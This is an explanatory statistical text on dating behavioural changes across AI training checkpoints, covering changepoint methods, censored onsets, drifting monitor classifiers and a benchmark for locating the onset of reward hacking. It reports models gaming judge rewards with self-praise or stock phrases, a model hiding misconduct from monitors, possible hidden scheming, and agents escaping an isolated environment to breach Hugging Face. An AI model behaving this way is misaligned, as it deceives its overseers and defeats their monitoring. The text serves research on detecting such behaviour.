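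The method can also misplace the first change it finds, because one of the two parts still contains other changes. The University of Washington notes recommend a second pass that dates each change again, using only the scores between the changes immediately before and after it.

**PELT** (pruned exact linear time), which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley introduced in 2012, finds the set of changes with the lowest total cost, including the penalties. It works through the series from the start:

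1. For each checkpoint t, it tries every earlier checkpoint s as the end of the previous segment. It adds the lowest cost of fitting the scores up to s, the cost of a single level from s + 1 to t, and one penalty. The smallest total is the lowest cost up to t.
2. It discards s from later searches if the cost up to s plus the cost of the single level is already at least as high as the lowest cost up to t. From then on, starting a new segment after t is always at least as good as continuing the one that began after s.

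PELT finds the spike because it compares complete sets of changes. Its speed matters for series with many thousands of points, but 100 scores have only 5,050 possible segments, so even a method without pruning finishes almost immediately.

The result of an exact search still depends on the rule for how many changes to accept. In one simulation in the lecture notes, a series of 160 points had three jumps of one standard deviation, one up and two down. BIC found the right number of jumps more often than significance tests did, and the tests often found only one jump. When all three jumps went up, the tests did better than BIC.

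### How precise the date can be

If the split is j checkpoints away from the true change, j scores are on the wrong side. This usually makes the fit worse, but noise in those scores can make it better. The smaller the jump, the more misplaced scores it takes before the fit is reliably worse. Scores far from the change are rarely placed on the wrong side and only help to estimate the two levels.

For one step of size δ with independent noise, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the date is

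estimated date ± 11(σ/δ)² observations.

In the running example, σ and δ are equal, so the interval is 11 checkpoints either way. A series of 1,000 checkpoints would give the same interval. A jump twice as large would reduce the interval to about three checkpoints either way.

The constant comes from Bai, who showed in 1993 that, for small jumps in long series, the error in the date follows a fixed distribution once we multiply it by (δ/σ)². *Estimation Of A Change Point In Multiple Regression Models* (Bai, 1997) derives the distribution function, which puts 95% of these rescaled errors between −11.03 and 11.03. *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break* (Elliott and Müller, 2004) gives the complete interval, which adds one observation on each side. Strictly, Bai's interval for the running example is therefore 12 checkpoints either way.

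Changes that matter can be too small to date. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point* (2018) gives the example of US economic growth, which had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points per quarter between 1970 and 2018. A fall of 0.25 points in the quarterly average would be a serious slowdown, but the formula would give an interval of 113 quarters, or 28 years, on either side of its estimated date.

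Even these wide intervals can be too optimistic. Elliott and Müller calculated how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true date, which depends on (δ/σ)√T. For a jump as large as the noise in the middle of the series, their results correspond to:

| Scores in the series | Chance that a test detects the change | Chance that the interval contains the date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 95% | 86% |
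| 144 | 100% | 93% |

With 100 scores, the chance is about 90%. A longer series therefore makes the interval more trustworthy without making it narrower. The interval is less trustworthy with fewer scores partly because the formula needs the size of the jump, which least squares tends to overestimate by picking a split where noise has increased the difference.

Elliott and Müller propose a safer method, which assumes a change at each possible date in turn and tests whether the series contains another change elsewhere. The confidence set contains every date for which the test detects no other change. The set can be wide, and the method only works for a single change. A simpler alternative is to keep every split whose sum of squares is within 7.35σ² of the smallest. This threshold also relies on a large-sample approximation, but the method doesn't require an estimate of the jump's size, and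 it shows when two separate periods fit about equally well.

### Retesting saved checkpoints

If the developer has kept the weights, more testing after the run can narrow the interval. In the running example, using 900 questions per checkpoint instead of 100 reduces sampling noise from 4 points to 1.3. Between-checkpoint noise stays at 3 points, so total noise falls from 5 points to 3.3 and the interval shrinks from 11 checkpoints either way to about 5. Unlimited questions would reduce it only to about 4.

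Slow fluctuations in the model widen the interval further. Bai shows that for correlated noise, σ² in the formula has to include the correlations between scores, however far apart the checkpoints are. The last column of the table uses the same correlated noise as the CUSUM example, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring checkpoints.

| Questions per checkpoint | Total noise, in points | Interval, independent noise | Interval, correlated noise |
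|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | ±11 | ±19 |
| 400 | 3.6 | ±6 | ±14 |
| 900 | 3.3 | ±5 | ±13 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 | ±4 | ±12 |

*Approximate 95% interval for the date, in checkpoints.*

The first few hundred questions give most of the benefit. The developer can also save effort by retesting only the checkpoints near the estimated date, such as 40 to 80, since the others are almost certainly on the correct side of the split. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so it is safest to fit the two levels to the retested checkpoints alone. The developer could instead ask each of the original 100 questions nine times, which has the same effect here because all the questions are equally hard.

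Combining several tests also adds evidence. *Common breaks in means and in variances for panel data* (2010) explains how to build a confidence interval for a date that many series share. If four tests have the same jump at the same checkpoint and their noise is independent, the interval is a quarter as wide. The gain is smaller if the tests share noise that varies from checkpoint to checkpoint. Combining training runs with different seeds is riskier, because the date may differ between runs. The copying skill in the Pythia models, for instance, appeared at widely varying steps.

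### Grammar in an OPT model

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* tries to find when a model begins to prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, or the reverse. The researchers trained a small model with Meta's OPT design on 100 million words and tested checkpoints up to step 30,800. They used 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 types of grammatical contrast from BLiMP. For each type, they tracked the difference in log perplexity between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Perplexity is high when the model gives a text a low probability.

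They dated the change in each gap in two ways. The first, which they call CUSUM although it differs from the alarm rule of that name, picks the split with the largest difference between the means before and after it, without the square-root correction. The second uses ruptures, an open-source Python library that includes binary segmentation and PELT, with a cost function that responds to changes in the mean and to other changes in the distribution.

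The two dates are within 1,000 steps of each other for only 2 of the 67 types. The uncorrected difference puts 18 changes at step 350, the earliest date in the results, and 19 at step 20,000 or later. Noise at the ends of the series could explain some of these dates, and gradual change could explain others. If the curve is a straight line, the uncorrected difference is the same at every split. If the curve rises quickly and then levels off, the difference is largest at the earliest split, and if the rise keeps speeding up, it is largest at the latest.

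The dates from the ruptures library all fall on just five checkpoints, between steps 3,450 and 9,750. This may be because the researchers kept the library's default setting, which considers only every fifth point as a possible split. If so, the dates can't be more precise than the gaps of 1,350 to 1,950 steps between those checkpoints.

The conclusions also depend on the method. For the nine types that the model got wrong early in the run and right later, the average date of the change is 20,367 with the uncorrected difference but 6,994 with ruptures. The researchers prefer the first method because it separates the types more clearly, and they report that these nine changed significantly later than the rest. But they had selected the nine because the sign of the gap differed between the first and last 30% of checkpoints, which favours types that change late.

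The dates for individual types are therefore too unreliable to use. The broader claim, that much of the model's grammar developed around steps 5,000 to 7,000, has some separate support, because the attention weights of different layers began to diverge around steps 4,000 to 6,000. These results come from a single random seed, so the changes might happen at different steps in another run.

### PELT on Pythia checkpoints

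In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) applied PELT to a measure of how abruptly a simple classifier's accuracy rises from one layer of a model to the next. The classifier predicts information, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from each layer. Rahbar calculated this index at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 200 sentences per task. Each segment had to contain at least three checkpoints. PELT found a change at step 256 in the 410-million-parameter model and none in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

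In the smaller model, the average index rose from 39.6 before the change to 66.0 after it, but a single checkpoint accounts for the whole increase. The index peaked near 300 at step 1,000, which Rahbar thinks is probably an artefact of the curve fitting, and was mostly between 10 and 30 from step 4,000. Without the peak, the average after the change is about 40, the same as before it.

The date is still unreliable if the peak is included. The residual standard deviation is then at least 60, more than twice the supposed jump of 26. The two averages differ by about one standard error at most, which is far too little evidence of a change when the split was chosen as the best of all possible ones. The formula would give an interval of at least 57 checkpoints on either side of the date, but the series has only 19. PELT with squared error would report such a change only if the penalty was very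 low.

Rahbar takes the date as evidence that the change came before the model formed induction heads, at about step 2,000. Induction heads are attention heads that help the model continue repeated text. The two dates are many steps apart, but only two of the 19 checkpoints lie between them, so an error of three checkpoints would remove the difference.

The negative result for the larger model is no more informative. Its index was near zero at the start, ranged from 100 to 291 between steps 128 and 1,000, and was near zero again from step 4,000. The model changed twice if these values are real, but Rahbar suspects they are artefacts, in which case the series is too noisy to show whether the model changed at all. Testing with more sentences could settle this. Repeating the analysis on the ten runs of the smaller model's size that Baherwani and colleagues used could show whether step 256 matters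 for that model.

### Awareness of being tested in OLMo 3

Sometimes it is enough to know which stage of training a behaviour grew in. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) investigated when Ai2's reasoning model began to write, in the reasoning before its answer, that it might be in a test. An earlier study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute had found such remarks nearly twice as often in OLMo 3.1 as in OLMo 3. The two models have the same training data, but OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

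Bharadwaj and Kirk gave each checkpoint the same 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, eight times each, and had another language model look for the remarks. They tested checkpoints from every stage of training:

- At the last of five pretraining checkpoints, the remarks appeared in only about 1.2% of the reasoning texts.
- During fine-tuning on example answers, they were common from the start and then became slightly rarer.
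- After training on pairs of better and worse answers, they were much rarer. This stage has only one public checkpoint.
- Over ten checkpoints of reinforcement learning, from step 50 to step 2,300, they became about 1.5 times as frequent on average.

The training data help to explain the first rise. The two middle stages share 6,735 safety prompts. For these prompts, 21% of the example answers contained such remarks, compared with 8% of the better answers and 1.6% of the worse ones in the pairs. The lower share in the better answers may also explain the later drop. However, the remarks were still more common in the better answers than in the worse ones, so training on the pairs might have been expected to encourage them.

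The reinforcement learning checkpoints support a rise in frequency during the stage, but not a particular date for it. The frequency fluctuates, and Bharadwaj and Kirk don't report a changepoint fit. They estimate an effective sample size of about 200 per benchmark and checkpoint, because repeated answers to the same prompt are similar. At a frequency of 5%, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points, while a 1.5-fold rise would add 2.5 points. Even if the rise were a sudden jump, the interval for its date would be about four of the ten checkpoints in either direction, or roughly 1,000 training steps.

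The five benchmarks also tend to rise and fall together, as they would if noise between checkpoints affected them all, so they aren't five independent results. Testing more checkpoints from this stage would help separate the fluctuations from the trend. Showing whether reinforcement learning usually has this effect would require more training runs.

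## When only part of the change was recorded

Bharadwaj and Kirk had only one public checkpoint from an entire training stage of OLMo 3, so they could not tell when during that stage the remarks about being tested became rarer. Incomplete records are common because developers delete checkpoints, stop runs early and rely on classifiers that mislabel logs. The missing part of the record determines what a researcher can still recover.

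### Onsets between checkpoints

Suppose a model lacks a skill at step 20,000 and has it at step 40,000, with no test in between. The onset is then interval-censored, meaning we know only that it lies between those two steps. If every step in the gap is equally likely, naming step 40,000 as the onset puts it 10,000 steps too late on average. Using the midpoint removes that bias and has a standard error of the gap's width divided by √12, or about 5,800 steps. These estimates assume the two test results are correct. A noisy test can put the onset in the wrong gap.

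With several runs, we can estimate how onsets are distributed. Suppose ten runs with different seeds are tested at steps 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. One run gains the skill between the first two tests, three between steps 20,000 and 40,000, three between steps 40,000 and 80,000, and three don't have it by the end. The shares of runs with the skill at the four tests are 0%, 10%, 40% and 70%. Unless we assume something about the distribution, we can't estimate it in more detail than this. The median onset lies somewhere between steps 40,000 and 80,000, and the mean could be anything above 43,000, because the last three runs might gain the skill much later or never. Dropping those three and using midpoints for the rest gives a mean of about 41,000, which is below that minimum.

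A more precise answer requires an assumed distribution. Each run then contributes the probability that its onset falls in its own gap. If the chance of onset is a constant λ per step, a gap from a to b contributes

e^(−λa) − e^(−λb),

and a run without the skill at step 80,000 contributes e^(−80,000λ). The λ that maximises the product of all ten gives a median of 51,000 steps and a mean of 74,000. The data at least confirm that the median is in the right gap. The mean depends heavily on the assumption that the last three runs would have gained the skill at the same rate as the others.

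Runs tested at different steps have overlapping gaps. The statistician Bruce Turnbull published a method for this in 1976. It cuts the time axis at every test date, gives each piece an equal probability, and then repeats two steps until the probabilities settle:

1. It splits each run's onset among the pieces in that run's gap, in proportion to their current probabilities.
2. It averages these shares over all runs to get the new probabilities.

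If one run's onset lies between steps 10,000 and 30,000 and another's lies between 20,000 and 40,000, the estimated probability that an onset falls in the overlap, steps 20,000 to 30,000, starts at 0.33. With repeated updates it rises to 0.50, then 0.67, and eventually 1. Two runs are too few to conclude that all onsets fall in that range, so the method needs many runs.

These estimators also assume that the time a run ends is unrelated to the onset of the change. If developers stop runs that seem about to go wrong, the stopped runs would have changed sooner than the others, so the estimated onsets are too late.

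### Attention circuits in three models

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) dated the appearance of induction heads and attention sinks in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu used eight to ten checkpoints from each model. Attention sinks are heads that put most of their attention on the first token, whatever the text is about. A head counts as an induction head if its attention to the token it should copy is at least 50 times a baseline, and as a sink if its attention to the first token is at least 30 times a baseline.

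Xu dates each change to the first tested checkpoint that shows it. In OLMo, three induction heads are present at 23 billion training tokens and sinks make up half of all heads at 264 billion, so Xu reports a ratio of 11.5. The checkpoints tested just before these were at 10 billion and 117 billion tokens, respectively, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 (117/23) to 26 (264/10).

| Model | Reported ratio | Ratios that the checkpoints allow |
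|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 11.5 | 5 to 26 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 21 | At least 5 |
| Pythia 1B | About 50 | 13 to 280 |

*Training tokens at which half of all heads are sinks, divided by training tokens at which there are three induction heads.*

The order of the two changes is clear in all three models, because the gaps between checkpoints that contain them don't overlap. Xu's claim that the changes are a factor of 10 to 20 apart in the OLMo family is more precise than the checkpoints justify.

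OLMoE's induction heads are already present at its first published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. Their onset is left-censored, meaning we know only that they had formed by then. Further testing of the public checkpoints can't show more precisely when they formed.

The shape of a rise is even harder to recover than its date. In OLMo, the share of sinks goes from 7.4% at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion, with no test in between. That gap is 147 billion tokens, about half of Pythia's entire run, and a steady rise of 0.4 percentage points per billion tokens would fit the two values as well as a sudden jump would. Xu calls the change a sharp phase transition, in contrast to gradual rises in the other two models, but acknowledges that it could be sharper or smoother than it appears. Pythia's share rose from zero to 10.9% between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, an average of 2 points per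 billion, which is five times OLMo's average. OLMo's rise looks sharper than Pythia's because the study spaces its checkpoints by multiples of training tokens instead of equal amounts, and OLMo's rise per doubling of tokens is the steepest of the three.

A coarse grid of checkpoints can also make separate changes appear simultaneous. In Pythia, the first sinks and the first three induction heads both show up at 6.3 billion tokens. Xu attributes this to the grid and doesn't take it as evidence of a single transition. The same paper reports that the strongest head's induction score was already 125 times the baseline at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, so at least one induction head had formed by then. Public Pythia checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 fall in the gap before 6.3 billion tokens. Counting both kinds of head at those checkpoints might show which came first, though it couldn't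 separate changes that happened within the same thousand steps.

Each model comes from a single training run, so the dates may not hold for other seeds.

### Runs that end soon after the change

If the running example stops at checkpoint 64, it has 60 scores from before the jump and four from after it. The expected difference between the two means, in standard errors, is

(0.05/0.05) × √(60 × 4/64) = 1.9.

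This is just short of the 1.96 needed when the date of the change is known, and well short of the roughly 3 needed after a search. The difference at the true split will reach 3 in only about one series in seven. A longer baseline would hardly help, because the mean of the four changed scores is noisy. Even with an unlimited number of earlier scores, the expected difference would be only 2.0. With the current baseline, it would take about 11 changed checkpoints to raise the expected difference to 3.

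The developer can sometimes get more evidence after a run has stopped. Retesting all 64 checkpoints with unlimited questions would raise the expected difference to 3.2. The developer could also resume the run from its last checkpoint to produce more checkpoints that show the change. Resuming properly requires the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training algorithm uses to size its updates. It also means continuing to train a model whose training may have been stopped for good reason.

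The reason for stopping affects the estimate too. Suppose a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 ended the run, and its sum was last at zero four checkpoints earlier. To reach the threshold, those four scores must average at least

0.5 + 5/4 = 1.75

standard deviations above the baseline. In the running example that is 0.2875, although the true rate after the jump is 0.25. Anyone who takes the average of these scores as the new level will estimate a jump of at least 8.75 points instead of 5. The alarm came quickly because the scores happened to be high. Asking the last few checkpoints new questions removes the part of this bias that comes from sampling luck.

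### Gradual rises cut short

Ending a run early costs much more evidence when the change is gradual. Suppose we know the baseline, and from some checkpoint onwards the success rate rises by b per checkpoint. After j checkpoints the rate is bj above the baseline. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the best test of this rise against no change has an expected z-score whose square is

(b²/σ²)(1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ b²n³/(3σ²)

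after n checkpoints. This squared z-score is a measure of the evidence, and it grows with the cube of n. Half of the rise therefore gives about an eighth of the evidence. It contains half as many scores, and their average squared distance from the baseline is only a quarter as large.

For example, let the rate rise from 0.20 to 0.30 over 30 checkpoints, with the 5 points of noise from the running example:

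| Share of the rise seen | Rate reached | Expected z-score |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.233 | 1.3 |
| One half | 0.250 | 2.3 |
| All | 0.300 | 6.5 |

After a sudden jump, by contrast, half as many changed checkpoints give half the evidence if the baseline is known.

The figures in the table are optimistic because they assume that we also know when the rise began. If the record contains only the rise and no baseline, the evidence for a slope still grows with the cube of n but is a quarter as large. Recording only part of the rise loses more evidence when the rise starts slowly. If the departure from the baseline grows with the square of the time since onset, the evidence grows with the fifth power of that time, so the first half of the rise gives 1/32 of the evidence from the full rise.

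Missing part of the rise affects the estimated onset date less. If we fit a straight rise from a known baseline, the onset has a standard error of about 2σ/(b√n). In the example, this is 5.5 checkpoints when the whole rise is recorded and 7.7 when only half is. The formula works only if the rise is clear, and a rise with a z-score of 2.3 is hardly clear.

Scores recorded partway through a rise aren't enough to determine where it would have ended, and therefore how long it would have lasted. A rate that has climbed in a straight line to 0.25 could stop there or continue to 0.90, and the scores so far would look the same in both cases.

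Assuming an S-shaped curve doesn't help much until the curve starts to level off. Write the rise above the baseline as A/(1 + e^(−(t − c)/s)), where A is the total rise, c the midpoint and s the timescale. Long before the midpoint, this is approximately

A e^(−c/s) × e^(t/s).

The early scores depend on the total rise A and the midpoint c only through the product A e^(−c/s). Doubling A and moving c later by 0.69s leaves that product, and therefore the early scores, unchanged.

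The S-curve from the comparison of onset definitions rises from 0.20 to 0.60, with a midpoint at checkpoint 60.5 and a timescale of 8 checkpoints. A second curve with the same timescale rises from 0.20 to 1.00, with its midpoint at checkpoint 66. At checkpoint 50, the first is at 0.285 and the second at 0.295. With 5 points of noise in each score, even the best test on all the scores up to then would separate the curves by only about 0.3 standard errors. To choose between them, a researcher would need outside information, such as the final level in earlier runs of the same recipe.

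### Logs read by an imperfect classifier

In reinforcement learning, the record is often a log of what the model did, and a classifier labels each attempt as containing the behaviour of interest or not. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour during its training runs. These counts help it decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

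Let p be the true share of attempts with the behaviour. The classifier flags a fraction r of those attempts, its hit rate, and a fraction f of all the others, its false-positive rate. The share of attempts that it flags is

q = rp + f(1 − p) = f + (r − f)p.

If p changes by Δ while r and f stay constant, q changes by (r − f)Δ. In the running example, p rises from 0.20 to 0.25. With a hit rate r of 0.80 and a false-positive rate f of 0.10, q rises from 0.24 to 0.275, which is 3.5 percentage points instead of 5.

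The jump still happens at the same checkpoint, but it is harder to date. For 100 attempts per checkpoint, the total noise in q is about 4.8 points, nearly as much as before, so the 95% interval widens from 11 checkpoints either way to about 20. A researcher can convert the flagged share back into an estimate of the true one with

p = (q − f)/(r − f).

This corrects the size of the jump but magnifies the noise by the same factor, so the interval stays as wide.

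Constant errors do shift any onset defined by a fixed threshold. On the same S-curve, the true rate reaches 0.50 at checkpoint 70, but the flagged share doesn't reach 0.50 until checkpoint 82, when the true rate is 0.57. Lowering the threshold for the flagged share to 0.45 corrects this delay.

Errors that drift during training are more serious. If the true rate stays at 0.20 while the false-positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the flagged share rises by 0.80 × 6 = 4.8 points, almost as much as the jump in the running example. Drift can also hide a real change. If the true rate jumps from 0.20 to 0.25 while the hit rate falls from 0.80 to 0.66, the flagged share stays at 0.24. When drift overlaps with a real change without cancelling it, the estimated date of the change moves towards the time of the drift.

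A classifier's hit rate will probably drift during a training run. The model's reasoning may become shorter or stranger, and a classifier that learned from earlier text may not recognise the same behaviour. The model can also learn to conceal the behaviour, as OpenAI found when a model got less reward for reasoning that revealed misconduct. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers a monitor, according to Diario TI's article *OpenAI* (2026). A change in the mix of tasks can also shift the overall hit rate, since hit rates may differ between tasks. OpenAI lists changing tasks and missed misbehaviour among the limits of its monitoring, and it makes models easier to compare by giving them all the same set of past conversations. The same could be done with checkpoints, but the hit rate could still change as the model's writing changes.

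A researcher can check for drift by having careful reviewers read a random sample of attempts from several stages of the run, including attempts that the classifier did not flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a sample of this kind in OpenAI's monitoring. A lightweight first screen selects activity for closer review, and OpenAI also reviews a random 5% of the rest. Frontier reinforcement learning runs skip the first screen, so this sample can't be used to estimate misses in those runs. A training run would need a similar sample of the activity that the next reviewer lets through.

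Samples of unflagged attempts have to be large when the behaviour is rare. Suppose reviewers read 5% of 20,000 unflagged attempts and find three cases. This suggests about 60 misses in total, but the 95% interval runs from 12 to 175. If the classifier correctly flagged 140 cases, its hit rate could be anywhere from 44% to 92%. Reviewers would not notice a fall from 80% to 66% with a sample this size.

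### Behaviour that nobody recorded

If none of 300 logged attempts from some period shows a behaviour, we can be 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than about 1% of attempts, provided that the classifier would have recognised it. If nobody logged the attempts or saved the weights, no statistical method can recover how often the behaviour occurred in that period. It could have been absent, or it could have appeared in every attempt and then faded.

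Researchers can run new tests on an old model if its weights were saved, but the weights don't record what the model did in training. Its behaviour also depended on random choices, the tasks it was given at the time and sometimes outside systems. A new test can show that a checkpoint will cheat in a similar situation, but not whether it cheated in the original one or was rewarded for it.

Someone who has only a model's final weights may have no reason to suspect that some of its heads were once strong induction heads. Xu found that the two strongest induction heads in OLMoE's first published checkpoint scored 165 and 156 times the baseline, but only 3 and 1 times the baseline by the end of training.

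Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worries about a similar pattern with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. A tendency to scheme might be visible in the model's reasoning midway through training but hidden by the final checkpoint. Apollo thinks there is a slightly better than even chance that scheming, if it arises, would develop roughly this way, but says it is very uncertain. Apollo isn't neutral, since it plans to carry out the outside assessments of training runs that it recommends. Even if the chance is much lower, it makes sense to keep the evidence, because nobody can recreate it later.

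Complete logs let a developer replay past activity through a new monitor. OpenAI did this in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), using the activity of the agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the new monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. This result probably overstates what the monitoring would have caught, because OpenAI expanded it after the incident and knew which case it had to detect. Diario TI points out that no independent validation has been published and that OpenAI gives no detection rates. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts several earlier warnings that the company missed or did not act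 on.

### Records that keep later dating possible

Developers don't have to test every checkpoint they save. An untested checkpoint costs only storage, and if an onset later turns out to lie nearby, testing it can narrow the gap. Other records help with the other kinds of missing data:

| Record | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Weights of untested checkpoints | Narrowing the gap that contains an onset |
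| Optimizer state and position in the training data | Resuming a run that ended too soon |
| Each answer, with the versions of the prompt and grader | Comparing checkpoints question by question and spotting changes in the test |
| Full transcripts of training attempts, with step and task | Reading the whole run again with a single classifier |
| Random samples checked by careful reviewers | Estimating the classifier's errors at each stage |
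| A log of interventions and the reason the run ended | Separating changes that the developers caused from others, and judging whether the stopping rule biased the scores |

Transcripts are more useful than the flags or scores derived from them. If the developer updates the classifier halfway through a run, a researcher with the transcripts can apply the new version to both halves. This removes differences in the results caused by the update, but not those caused by changes in the model's writing.

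Storage limits matter most for weights. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a 100-billion-parameter model takes 200 gigabytes, and 100 of them take 20 terabytes, not counting the optimizer state. A developer who has to delete some should keep each checkpoint until a change at that point in training would probably have set off an alarm. In the running example, keeping the latest 30 or so would usually cover both the CUSUM's delay and the uncertainty about when the change happened. Older checkpoints can be thinned out where the scores are flat, though this could still delete the checkpoints from a brief spike that the tests missed.

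Apollo Research also proposes that developers record what they saw and did each time they branch a run, replace a training task or add data partway through. This log helps researchers date changes because an intervention can itself produce a changepoint. It also shows which earlier checkpoint a resumed run started from. Without that information, a researcher might order the scores by date and combine two branches into one series, creating a false jump where they meet.

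Good records also reduce how much a developer has to disclose to outsiders. Apollo suggests starting with two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and sharing only the training data used between them. If checkpoints are saved closer together, the developer has to share less data and outside researchers have fewer possible causes to examine.

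## Finding the onset of reward hacking in training logs

A researcher with full transcripts of a training run can search for the step at which reward hacking began. Checking the answer is harder, because the true onset is unknown in an ordinary run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by building a known flaw into the reward. The paper uses this set-up, called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), to test an agent that reads the training log and estimates when hacking began.

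### A judge with a known flaw

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a model on open-ended tasks, such as answering medical questions, where no simple program can check the answer. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. If the judge gives higher scores to answers that contain self-praise, the model can earn more reward by praising itself than by answering better. Real judges have many such biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting.

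CHERRL splits the reward between two judges. One scores the quality of the answer from 0 to 1, which gives the clean reward. The other checks only whether the answer contains one chosen feature, the shortcut. The model then trains on

clean reward + α × b,

where b is 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 if it isn't. In the main experiments α is 0.5, so the shortcut is worth as much as half the quality scale.

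The experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with one training run for each combination of four shortcuts and two datasets. The shortcuts were particular words, a warm closing tone, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. The datasets were VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions). In six of the eight runs, the model ended up hacking the reward, and the training reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. It did not do so in the runs with tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, perhaps because those features were too rare for the model to discover in time.

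Training without any bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The other two HealthBench runs that ended in hacking scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they lost most of the gain from training but stayed above the starting score.

### The reference onset

The researchers combine two signals to find when the hacking began. The reward gap is the average difference between the training reward and the clean reward over all outputs at a step. Shortcut prevalence is the percentage of high-scoring outputs (training reward of at least 0.99) in which a fixed set of text patterns detects the shortcut.

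The method smooths the gap and the prevalence with a centred five-step mean (t − 2 to t + 2). The onset is the first step at which both smoothed values reach their thresholds. Three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%) make 12 pairs, and each pair gives an onset. The reference point is the most common onset, with ties going to the earlier step, and the reference interval runs from the earliest onset to the latest.

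The smoothing uses values from up to two steps ahead, so it can date a sudden rise up to two steps early, which is small compared with most of the detectors' errors. The thresholds affect the dates more. In the VerInstruct format run, where the shortcut spread gradually, the 12 dates range from step 301 to step 443.

The bonus is all or nothing, so the reward gap equals α times the share of outputs that earn it. With α = 0.5, the three gap thresholds correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of outputs. The clean reward cancels out of the gap, and the rule does not require quality to stop improving. The reference onset therefore marks when the shortcut became common, which may be before it began to do harm.

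The link to α also complicates an experiment that varied the size of the bonus. In the VerInstruct format run, raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the reference point from step 316 to step 262, but shortcut prevalence reached 30% at almost the same step (311 and 312, respectively). If the gap thresholds stayed the same, a gap of 0.08 required 27% of outputs to earn the small bonus but only 8% to earn the large one, so most of the 54-step shift could come from how the reference point is defined. In the HealthBench wording run, the larger bonus probably did speed up the hacking, since prevalence reached 20% at step 80 with the large bonus and step 139 with the small one.

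**Checks by human readers.** In one version of the paper, two of the researchers rated how visible the shortcut was in high-scoring outputs, without knowing the training step or the reward. A third settled disagreements. The average rating was higher after the onset than before it in five of the six runs. However, in five of the six runs, at least 70% of the outputs sampled from 10 to 30 steps before the reference interval already showed the shortcut, if only weakly, and in the VerInstruct self-praise run all of them did. The samples were tiny, apparently ten outputs per period in each run.

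Selecting only high-scoring outputs explains some of this. An output with a clean reward of 0.5 joins the top group if it gets the bonus, but one without the bonus needs a nearly perfect clean reward. Suppose 5% of outputs use the shortcut, half of all outputs have a clean reward of at least 0.49, and 5% have one of at least 0.99. If shortcut use is unrelated to clean reward, the shortcut appears in 34% of the top group, enough to pass every prevalence threshold.

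The researchers therefore describe their reference as the onset of stable exploitation, not the first appearance of the shortcut. For a different check in the revised paper, five authors rated 120 outputs from four runs. This check measures how well the raters agreed but not whether their ratings rose at the onset, so it doesn't validate the dates.

### An agent that reads the log

The Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) is a language model with tools for reading the log, running Python and keeping track of hypotheses. For each output it can see the training step, the prompt, the rubric and the training reward, rescaled within each run. It can't see the clean reward, the bonus or the reference onset. In successful cases it works roughly as follows:

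1. It samples outputs from early, middle and late steps and looks for differences.
2. It proposes a shortcut that could explain them.
3. It measures how common that shortcut is at several steps.
4. It examines more steps between those where the shortcut is rare and those where it is common, which narrows the interval.
5. It checks that the shortcut persists in high-scoring outputs, then reports an onset with its evidence. If no hypothesis holds up, it can finish without an alert.

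In one attempt on the HealthBench wording run, the agent noticed that late outputs often ended with an invitation containing "feel free". It counted the phrase at different steps, scanned the steps where the count rose, and chose step 91, which is the reference point. This search resembles the halving method that Baherwani and colleagues used on Pythia checkpoints. A shortcut that appeared, vanished and returned could mislead either method.

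An attempt with a different underlying model, Qwen3-235B, failed on the VerInstruct wording run because it mostly compared the first step with the last. It correctly detected hacking but put the onset at step 631, the end of the run, instead of near the reference point at step 116.

The researchers also limited the number of tool calls. The agent tended to put the onset near the end of the run when it had very few calls. More calls generally brought its estimate closer to the reference date, though not steadily in every run. The agent could access the whole log at every limit, but to date the onset accurately it also had to examine the intermediate steps.

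### Results on six runs

The main comparison includes Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, working from the same log. One version used Qwen3.5-plus, the same underlying model as the best RHDA. The researchers also tested a simpler monitor, again with Qwen3.5-plus, that reads the trained model's written reasoning and answers and judges each sampled step separately.

| Run | Reference point (interval) | RHDA | Claude Code | Stepwise monitor |
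|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, wording | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
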